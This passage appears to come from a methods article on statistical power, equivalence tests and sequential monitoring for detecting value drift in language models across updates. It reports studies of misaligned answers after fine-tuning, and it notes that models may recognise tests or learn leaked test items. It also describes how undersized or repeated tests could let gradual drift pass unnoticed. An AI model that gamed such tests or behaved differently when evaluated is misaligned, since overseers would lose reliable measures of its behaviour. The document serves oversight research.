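A test may find no significant shift because the model is stable or because the test was too small to detect a change. Suppose an evaluator in the running case uses ten items and collects one answer per item from each version. The standard error is 14.5 points, so any estimate between −28 and +28 points is non-significant. If the update had lowered the rate of declining by five points, this test would miss the change about 94% of the time. A developer who treated non-significance as proof of stability could pass almost any update by running a small enough test.

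Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based the claim on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

No test can show that a shift is exactly zero, but researchers can test whether any shift is too small to matter, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would count as no meaningful change. If the margin is five points, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that the true shift is −5 points or lower and the hypothesis that it is +5 points or higher. An evaluator who rejects both at the 5% level can conclude that the shift lies inside the margin.

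This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between −5 and +5. A 90% interval is enough because the true shift cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so only one of the two tests can wrongly reject, with a probability of at most 5%.

With 95 items and ten answers per item from each version, the standard error is 1.78 points and the 90% interval extends 2.9 points each way. An estimate of −1 gives an interval from −3.9 to +1.9, which establishes equivalence. An estimate of −3 gives an interval from −5.9 to −0.1, which does not. An estimate of −3 is also not a significant shift, because significance requires a shift of about 3.5 points. Estimates between about 2.1 and 3.5 points in either direction are therefore inconclusive. With at least 156 items, every estimate would be significantly different from zero,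 have a 90% interval inside the equivalence margin, or both. Meeting both conditions indicates a real shift that is too small to matter.

In the neighbouring field of model compression, results are usually inconclusive. Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between language models and compressed copies that cost less to run in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. With a two-point margin, 7% of the comparisons established equivalence, and 71% showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

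### The number of items for an equivalence test

The sample size depends on how far the model has really shifted. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives approximations for two independent groups. For paired differences with variance V and a margin *m*, they become

*n* = (z_α + z_β/2)² × V/*m*² if the true shift is zero, and

*n* = (z_α + z_β)² × V/(*m* − |δ|)² if the true shift is δ.

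Here z_α is 1.645. When the true shift is zero, the test can fail at either end of the margin, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% at each end and z_β/2 is 1.28. When the true shift is well away from zero, nearly all the risk is at the closer end, so z_β is 0.84, but the true shift is also closer to the edge of the margin.

In the running case, V is 0.03 with ten answers per item. A five-point margin then requires these numbers of items for 80% power:

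| True shift (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 103 |
| 1 | 116 |
| 2 | 207 |
| 3 | 464 |
| 4 | 1,855 |

Planning for a true shift of zero is optimistic, because most updates probably change a model's answers a little. With 103 items, a harmless two-point shift would often produce an inconclusive result. For true shifts below about 0.75 points, the second formula gives fewer items than the first, and the evaluator should use the larger number. Halving the margin to 2.5 points increases the number of items needed at zero shift from 103 to 411.

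An evaluator who worries only that the model will decline less often can drop the test against the upper end of the margin. Assuming a true shift of zero, the evaluator then needs 75 items.

Singh's tables of the items needed to certify compressed models use z_β, but the correct value when the shift is zero is z_β/2. The resulting tests have about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For MMLU with a two-point margin and a typical rate of disagreement, the table lists 2,164 questions, but about 3,000 are needed. Lakens notes that detecting a difference takes slightly fewer items than establishing equivalence at the same margin. The same error explains why Singh states the opposite.

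### Setting the margin before seeing the result

The natural margin is the smallest shift that would change a decision. If nobody knows what that is, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for drift tests because it gives smaller tests wider margins. With 30 items and ten answers each, it would set the margin at about nine percentage points, so a fall from 85% to 77% could count as stability.

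*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a five-point margin in advance to test whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent on 62 questions. It justified the margin by pointing to the 30-to-48-point gap between these models and the next group. That is a reasonable argument for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't show that a five-point change in one model's values is harmless.

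Two of Kaplan's non-significant results for Qwen's self-interest differ widely in how much drift they rule out. With reasoning on, the 75% dose of harmful advice produced a shift of −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. With reasoning off, the 25% dose produced a shift of −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The first interval limits the shift to 2.9 points, but the second limits it only to 9.2. The −4.7 shift is probably real drift, since the score fell further at every larger dose.

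Even the tighter bound is less reassuring than it looks. The versions ran on different server instances, whose scores can differ by up to 3 points, and the interval does not account for that variation. The reference version gave a misaligned answer 3.4% of the time, so a 2.9-point fall in the score would nearly double that rate. Kaplan treated five points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not formally set that margin before measuring.

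Kaplan reports the bound and leaves readers to judge whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does the same and presents this as a way to avoid having researchers choose the margin. Readers with different needs can all use the bound. But a release decision still requires a margin set in advance, because anyone who sees a bound of 2.9 points first can easily decide that three points was acceptable all along.

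An equivalence result also covers only the average. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right.

### Slow drift over several updates

If each of five successive updates lowers the rate of declining by one percentage point, detecting the shift from a single update takes 7.85 × 0.03/0.01², or 2,355 items. It would still take 1,570 items if the shift were identical on every item, so that ω² was zero. Detecting the total shift of five points takes only 95 items if ω² across all five updates is still 0.01.

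If a model loses one point at every update, an evaluator who compares each version only with its predecessor will probably miss the drift. With 95 items, each comparison has about a 9% chance of detecting a one-point fall. Equivalence tests make matters worse. With 207 items, each one-point fall would pass as stable about 95% of the time, so the model could pass nearly every test while its score kept falling.

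Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the current one can pass a non-inferiority test and then become the standard for the next drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between versions. When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values.

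Comparing every version only with the original also fails, because after earlier improvements a version can fall a long way and still be no worse than the original. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. A policy that used only the original as its reference behaved almost as if it approved everything. In the running case, a model might improve from 85% to 92% and then drop to 84%, which is eight points below its predecessor but only one point below the original.

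Feng and colleagues therefore required each proposal to be acceptable against every previously approved version, testing the oldest first and stopping at the first failure. Because a proposal must pass every test, each test can use the full significance level assigned to that proposal. For a drift test, comparing with the original and the predecessor covers most of the risk, and adding the best earlier version checks for a gradual loss of past improvements.

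Tests for drift, unlike tests that certify stability, need the same correction as tests of several values. Testing an update against both the original model and its predecessor at 2.5% each takes about 21% more items than a single test at 5%. Even with this correction, if each update had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 updates that change nothing would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Feng and colleagues limit the expected errors within a moving window (15 rounds in their simulations), so the error allowance used by old tests becomes available again when those tests leave the window.

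A trend test also uses the versions between the first and the last. For each item, the evaluator fits a straight line to the scores of the original and its five successors, then tests whether the average slope across items differs from zero. If every item drifts steadily, detecting a slope of one point per update takes 77 items, compared with 95 for a direct comparison of the first and last versions. The advantage disappears when drift is sudden. If the whole five-point fall came with the last update, the fitted slope would be only 0.7 points per update and the trend test would need about 120 items. The trend test is therefore better used alongside the comparison with the original than in place of it.

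For more frequent monitoring, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection, which checks a stream of scores for a departure from its baseline distribution. These methods are designed to raise an alarm soon after a change while limiting false alarms. One of the best known, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the scores fall below the baseline, so many small shortfalls can add up to trigger an alarm.

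*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap way for an outside evaluator to detect when a model has been updated. It sampled five selected prompts 50 times each to create a reference for each of 53 model endpoints, then sent each prompt three more times every day for 23 days. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the detected changes, in which requests for a Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. These checks cannot show whether a model's values have shifted, but an evaluator can use them to decide when to run the full drift test.

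### Sampling the old version once and storing the answers

The old version serves as the reference for many comparisons, so the evaluator can question it heavily once and store the answers. With 100 stored answers per item and ten from each new version, the variance of a paired difference falls from 0.03 to 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.021. Detecting a five-point shift then takes 66 items instead of 95:

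| Stored answers per item | Items needed | Stored answers in total | New answers per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 950 | 950 |
| 30 | 74 | 2,220 | 740 |
| 100 | 66 | 6,600 | 660 |
| Unlimited | 63 | – | 630 |

Most of the benefit of a larger baseline comes from the first additional answers. Counting answers alone, storing 30 per item instead of ten saves more answers than it adds after about six updates, and storing 100 does so after about 20. A larger baseline breaks even sooner if items are expensive to write. An evaluator who already has 95 items can instead keep them all and collect only six answers per item from each new version. The larger baseline also reduces the number of items needed for an equivalence test at zero shift from 103 to 72.

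Sampling the baseline well also helps because its chance error affects every later comparison. That error is typically about one point with ten stored answers for each of 95 items, and about 0.4 points with 100 answers for each of 66 items. If the baseline happens to be one point too high, every later version will seem to have drifted down by a point, and the repeated result will look like confirmation.

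Something other than the model may have changed since the evaluator stored the answers. Storing more answers does not reduce the resulting error, just as adding items did not reduce the error from using two servers. Changes in the judge are easier to fix. Kaplan advises keeping every reply, not just its score, so that the same judge can score the old and new replies together.

If the old weights still exist, it is safer to rerun them alongside the new version. The evaluator can compare the fresh old answers with the stored ones to check the serving conditions. With 66 items, 100 stored answers and ten fresh ones, that check has an MDE of 3.6 points, so a non-significant result does not prove that conditions have stayed the same. The main comparison should therefore use the fresh answers, even though it needs 95 items again. Customers of a closed model can rerun the old version only until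 the provider withdraws it.

### Looking at the results before the test is finished

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds only for a number of queries fixed in advance. Evaluators who check results as they arrive therefore cannot use such an interval to stop as soon as the shift becomes significant. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports that testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches raises the false-alarm rate to 19%, and that 20 tests raise it to 25%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

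The simplest valid remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter cut-off. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a threshold of 1.07% at each look, which keeps the total at 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two standard rules for equally spaced looks. Pocock's rule requires the same number of standard errors every time, unlike the O'Brien–Fleming rule that Arcuschin and colleagues used. If the evaluator in the running case looks after every 19 items, these are the smallest estimated shifts, in points, that allow a report of drift:

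| Items so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| 38 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 57 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 76 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule suits most drift tests because its final cut-off is almost the same as a single-look test's. In simulations of online experiments with one interim look, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that the rule increased the maximum sample size by only 0.4% to 3.8%.

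Some methods let the evaluator check the results at any time, as often as they like. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes 24% of the current total each time the two versions disagree on an item. If only the old version declines, the total grows by 24%, and if only the new one declines, it shrinks by 24%. Without drift, both are equally likely, so the bettor gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every answer and report drift when it reaches $20. With the five-point fall in the running case, reaching $20 typically takes around 490 items with one answer each.

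In the actual method, a neural network trained on the earlier batches sets the bets. An adjustable tolerance allows for small changes, but failing to reach $20 does not show that a change is within that tolerance. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models and tested whether the method could detect the change in how toxic their replies were. It detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 prompts, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

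A confidence sequence extends this idea to intervals. It gives a new interval after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. An evaluator can stop when the interval excludes zero, which shows drift, or when it lies inside the margin, which shows stability. Stopping early saves more answers when the result is clearer. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used this approach to determine which of 395 models were among the top three on MMLU, and needed 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far from the top. For the 20 best models alone, it needed 31%.

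### Reusing items or replacing them

Using the same items for every version preserves the pairing that makes drift tests efficient. If the old version is gone and the evaluator gives the new one a fresh set of items, the differences in difficulty between items no longer cancel. In the running case, the evaluator would need about 338 items for each version instead of 95.

Test items can leak if a provider trains on the questions customers send or on a published test. The new version may have learned the approved answers to those questions, so the test could show stability even if the model's behaviour elsewhere has drifted. A developer can cause a similar problem without training on the items, by trying many candidate updates and releasing the one that scores best on the test. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their approval policies by testing each proposed update only on data collected after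 it was submitted.

While the old version is still available, an evaluator can replace items without losing the pairing by giving the new items to both versions. A sensible arrangement is to keep a permanent private set for comparisons with the original and to write a fresh set at each update for the old and new versions to answer. If the new version seems stable on the permanent set but has shifted on the fresh one, leakage is a likely explanation. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between the two shifts takes about 189 items in each set, twice as many as the main test needs, because both estimates contain error.

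The fresh items must come from the same pool as the permanent ones, or a difference in subject matter could look like leakage. Kaplan has released the procedure that generated the questions, which helps other evaluators write more of the same kind. Kaplan also suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use to counter models that recognise tests. Such questions are harder to leak in advance, but the evaluator should still save each set and run it on the current version before the next update replaces it.

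## Whether published comparisons were large enough

Many published comparisons of language models were too small to detect the differences they reported or looked for. The evidence is strongest for capability tests that measure gains of about a point and for safety tests of rare harms. For value drift, the evidence comes from a handful of studies, some of which found shifts large enough for a small test to detect.

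Many researchers do not run statistical tests on the differences they report. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, puts the share of these benchmarks that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results at 16%. That figure does not measure power, because a paper may have run a test on too few items or had enough items without running one.

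### An early audit of language benchmarks

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how often experiments on language models had enough power. For capability tests they used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and gathered 119 comparisons of accuracy from 14 papers. The power of McNemar's test depends on how often two models disagree, which they estimated from the answers of ten strong models. They then compared the MDE for beating the best model of the time with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record:

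| Test set | Items | MDE (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues also estimated the power of each past experiment, replacing its reported improvement with one predicted from all the other comparisons. Only 46% of the experiments reached 80% power.

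They checked this kind of prediction on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Results on the validation data implied that 19 of 143 submissions had at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best. On the test data, 14 of those 19 (74%) showed a significant improvement, close to the expected share.

Their survey of human ratings is more relevant to value tests, because both kinds of study often score free text on a scale. It covered 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. In simulations with typical variation, 100 items and three raters gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale.

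### How a small test exaggerates a shift

A test with low power misses most real shifts and tends to overestimate the size of those it detects. In an example from Card and colleagues, a new model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, and both are tested on 500 questions. The models disagree on 10% of the questions, so on average only the new model is right on 30 and only the old one is right on 20.

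A split of 30 to 20 is not significant (p = 0.20). With 50 disagreements, McNemar's exact test requires a split of at least 33 to 17 for significance, a gain of 3.2 points. A true gain of 2 points is therefore detected only when chance raises the observed gain by more than a point, which happens about 25% of the time. The significant estimates average 1.9 times the true gain, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to almost 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

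At still lower power, a significant result can have the wrong sign. The ten-item drift test in the previous section had a standard error of 14.5 points. If the true shift were a fall of 5 points, about 6% of such tests would be significant. The significant estimates would average 34 points in size, about seven times the true shift, and one in six would show a rise.

### Capability comparisons in 2026

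Leaderboards overstate the top model's ability for a related reason. When many models have similar ability, the one at the top has usually also been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each one. They measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on that sample than on the full set, then rescaled the difference to the full number of tasks.

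In their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top 13 models were too close to separate with confidence. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, they picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

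The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. These small increases may still have been real, because luck had probably inflated the previous leader's score too. However, the median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and McNemar's test can't show a significant difference unless there are at least six tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. Even a model that solved every task its predecessor had solved, plus four more, would not have been significantly better.

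Chandrahas (2026) reports a milder result in *evalci*, which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results. Chandrahas compared every pair of nine models using their published MMLU scores, correcting for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points on a test with 14,042 questions.

This is weak evidence that MMLU was too small. Without the correction for 36 comparisons, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas also had only the overall scores, and so treated each pair of models as if they had answered different questions. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired analysis would probably find fewer doubtful gaps.

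Singh found a different problem in 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with an advance statement of how large a difference would count as negligible, or with the item-level results needed to check the claim. Five came with too little information to assess. Singh calculated that ten of the other 11 did have enough items for a margin of two points. The exception was the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, which had 1,838 items and needed 2,010.

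That verdict is somewhat too favorable, because correcting the error in Singh's formula, described in the previous section, raises every required sample size by about 39%. The GPTQ paper would then have needed about 2,780 items, and some of the other ten may also fall short. Still, the main problem with these claims was poor reporting, which more items would not have fixed.

### Safety tests and rare harms

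*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies a power calculation to eight public test suites. It supposes that one model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, and asks how often each suite would detect the difference:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
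| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The power is so low because few harmful replies are expected. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, the first model would give about five and the second about three. With the one-sided test used in the table, reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts for each model. A two-sided test would require 4,670, and it would lower the power with 520 prompts to about 15%.

The suites at the two ends of the range do not measure compliance with harmful requests. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The harm rates are also assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. A one-sided test needs only about 430 prompts per model to detect a fall from 8% to 4%, and half of the eight suites have adequate power to do so.

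Comparing the harmful-reply rates of two models is also harder than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its true rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a version meets a fixed limit, but too small to show that an update has doubled the rate of harmful replies.

According to the same paper, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a more harmful reply than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. If a later version had failed on the same four prompts and four new ones, its failure rate would have doubled, but the two versions would have differed on only four prompts, too few for a statistically significant result.

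Most safety documents provide less information than this. The paper's preliminary review of nine disclosures about frontier models found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between related answers, so readers could not work out how many independent observations the results contained.

### Telling 0.4% from 0.9%

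Rare rates are common in research on drift. Kaplan notes that published rates of broad misalignment after fine-tuning are often below 1% in open models, and considers a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. With one independent set of yes-or-no answers from each version, the number of answers needed per version is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)]/(*p*_B − *p*_A)².

With the two rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.00398 + 0.00892)/0.005², or about 4,050 answers per version, which Kaplan rounds to 4,000. At that size, the old version would give about 16 misaligned answers and the new one about 36. If related questions produce a design effect of three, the highest in Kaplan's data, each version would need about 12,000 answers.

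An evaluator cannot meet this requirement by asking a few questions many times. With 500 replies to each of its eight questions, the evaluation by Betley and colleagues would have 4,000 replies per version but only eight independent units.

Suppose the rate of misaligned answers rises by 4 points on one of the eight questions and stays the same on the other seven. The average rise is 0.5 points. The standard error across the eight questions is also 0.5 points, so the estimate is one standard error from zero, which is far from significant no matter how many replies are sampled per question.

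Such an evaluation could reliably detect an average rise of 0.5 points only if the standard deviation of the rise across questions were no more than about 0.4 points.

### What studies of drift could detect

Kaplan reviews several studies of how deployed models change over time and finds that none reports the smallest change it could detect. That minimum can be roughly estimated from the studies' designs.

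Naser (2026), as Kaplan describes the study, traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. A claim about one of those models depends on the number of distinct moral questions it answered. A claim that models in general are moving in one direction depends on the number of models, which is at most 14 independent units and fewer if models from the same developer change together. With 14 units,

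MDE = (2.16 + 0.87)/√14 = 0.81 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation of the changes across models was 5 points, the study could reliably detect an average change of about 4 points. It could easily miss a smaller average change, no matter how many questions each model answered.

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's behaviour at two dates two months apart using 14 opening prompts, so their comparison also had 14 units. Its MDE is therefore 0.81 standard deviations of the paired differences between conversations, or about 37 points if single conversations varied as much as single answers do in the running case. The reversal in behaviour they found was large enough to detect with 14 prompts, but the same design would usually have missed a shift of 10 or 20 points, and its estimate of the reversal's size is rough.

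The older study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou was much more sensitive because it used 1,506 opinion-poll questions. At the 27% rate of disagreement it found for GPT-3.5, the MDE for a net shift towards one kind of answer is 2.8 × √(0.27/1,506), or less than 4 points. This MDE is for the average over all the polls' subjects, so a shift on a single subject would have to be larger to be detected.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures how much results vary when nothing seems to have changed, by sending identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart. The answers matched 97.5% to 98.8% of the time, and the measure of the models' stance moved by at most 0.007. One component of the bias halved over seven weeks, which is clearly larger than this variation. A GPT model gave the same answer to only 85.6% of prompts after a few days, so each model needs its own baseline.

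Collecting too few answers can be as limiting as asking too few questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulated audits of the brands that language models recommend. With five answers to a single prompt in each condition, the power to detect even a large difference was only 15% to 19%, and reaching 80% power required 15 to 25 answers. These figures are less reliable than the others, since they come from one narrow use of language models and Żatuchin has withdrawn several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data.

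### Why some audits are too pessimistic

An audit can greatly overstate how many items a test needs if it treats paired results as two separate samples. Across the 11 benchmarks Singh studied, an unpaired analysis needed 2.3 to 14.7 times as many items as a paired one. Pairing and averaging also made Wang's comparisons of models several times more sensitive. In Card and colleagues' example, 500 questions would have been enough if the two models had agreed on 97.5% of them instead of 90%.

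The red-team calculation also assumes separate samples. Pairing the models' replies to the same prompts helps most when the safer model gives harmful replies only on prompts where the other model does too. The models then disagree on only 0.5% of prompts, and a two-sided McNemar's test needs about 1,580 prompts for 80% power instead of 4,670. SafetyBench has that many, but AdvBench and HarmBench do not. On AdvBench, the expected number of disagreements would be between two and three, so pairing alone would not give the comparison enough power.

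Repeated answers help more if the claim is limited to the prompts tested. Nine answers to each of AdvBench's 520 prompts would give 4,680 answers per model, enough to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% on those prompts. Whether the result held for other harmful requests would still depend on how much the shift varied between prompts.

Large shifts can be detected with few items. At the 75% dose with reasoning off, Kaplan's Qwen model became 30 points less likely to decline resources it did not need. Given how much that shift varied between items, a test with eight items, six paraphrases per item and two answers per paraphrase would have had about 80% power to detect it. An eight-item evaluation is therefore adequate for detecting changes this large, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model has changed by one point or has not changed.

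Pooling several models can also make rare behaviour measurable. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before. Distinguishing those two rates takes about 1,570 independent answers before fine-tuning and the same number after, or about 175 from each model at each stage. The pooled result supports a claim about the average effect on these models, not about any one of them.

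Pooling results across models cannot make up for having too few questions when every model answers the same ones. If one question is unusually sensitive to fine-tuning, it may raise the average for all nine models, and testing a tenth model would not remove that error.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers judge whether a finished test was large enough by putting the difference it found into a power formula. Card and colleagues advise against this because the resulting "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. Both depend on the estimated shift divided by its standard error. A result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an observed power of 50%, and one with a p-value of 0.32 always has 17%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered, even if the sample was very large.

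Suppose one drift test estimates a shift of −5 points with a standard error of 5, and another estimates −0.5 points with a standard error of 0.5. Both have a p-value of 0.32 and an observed power of 17%. But the minimum detectable effect (MDE), which depends on the standard error and not on the estimate, is 14 points for the first test and 1.4 points for the second. The first test could therefore have missed a serious change in the model's values, while the second would probably have detected a fall of two points.

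Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) used the standard error in this way in *Memory Canonicalization*. They tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes in clearer language would make different models interpret them more consistently. They call the problem drift, but they measured disagreement between models, not change in one model over time. Across 172 notes, clearer wording raised agreement about facts by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.46). The observed power would be about 11%, which adds no information beyond the p-value. Their MDE of 0.033 is more useful because it shows that the pilot could have missed an improvement more than three times as large as the one observed.

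Vadnere and Lonarkar also estimate that a conclusive study would need 10 to 15 times as many notes. That figure is much less reliable, because it assumes that the true effect equals the observed 0.009, while the 95% interval runs from −0.014 to 0.033. If the true effect were 0.02, fewer than three times as many notes would be enough. If it were zero, no number of notes would be enough. Some of their estimates also changed direction as the data came in.

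Readers can calculate the MDE of a published comparison from its 95% interval by multiplying half the interval's width by 1.43, the ratio of 2.8 to 1.96. For the memory pilot, half the width is 0.0235, which gives an MDE of 0.034, the same as the published figure apart from rounding. This method underestimates the MDE if the researchers treated repeated answers or paraphrases as independent, because that makes the interval too narrow.
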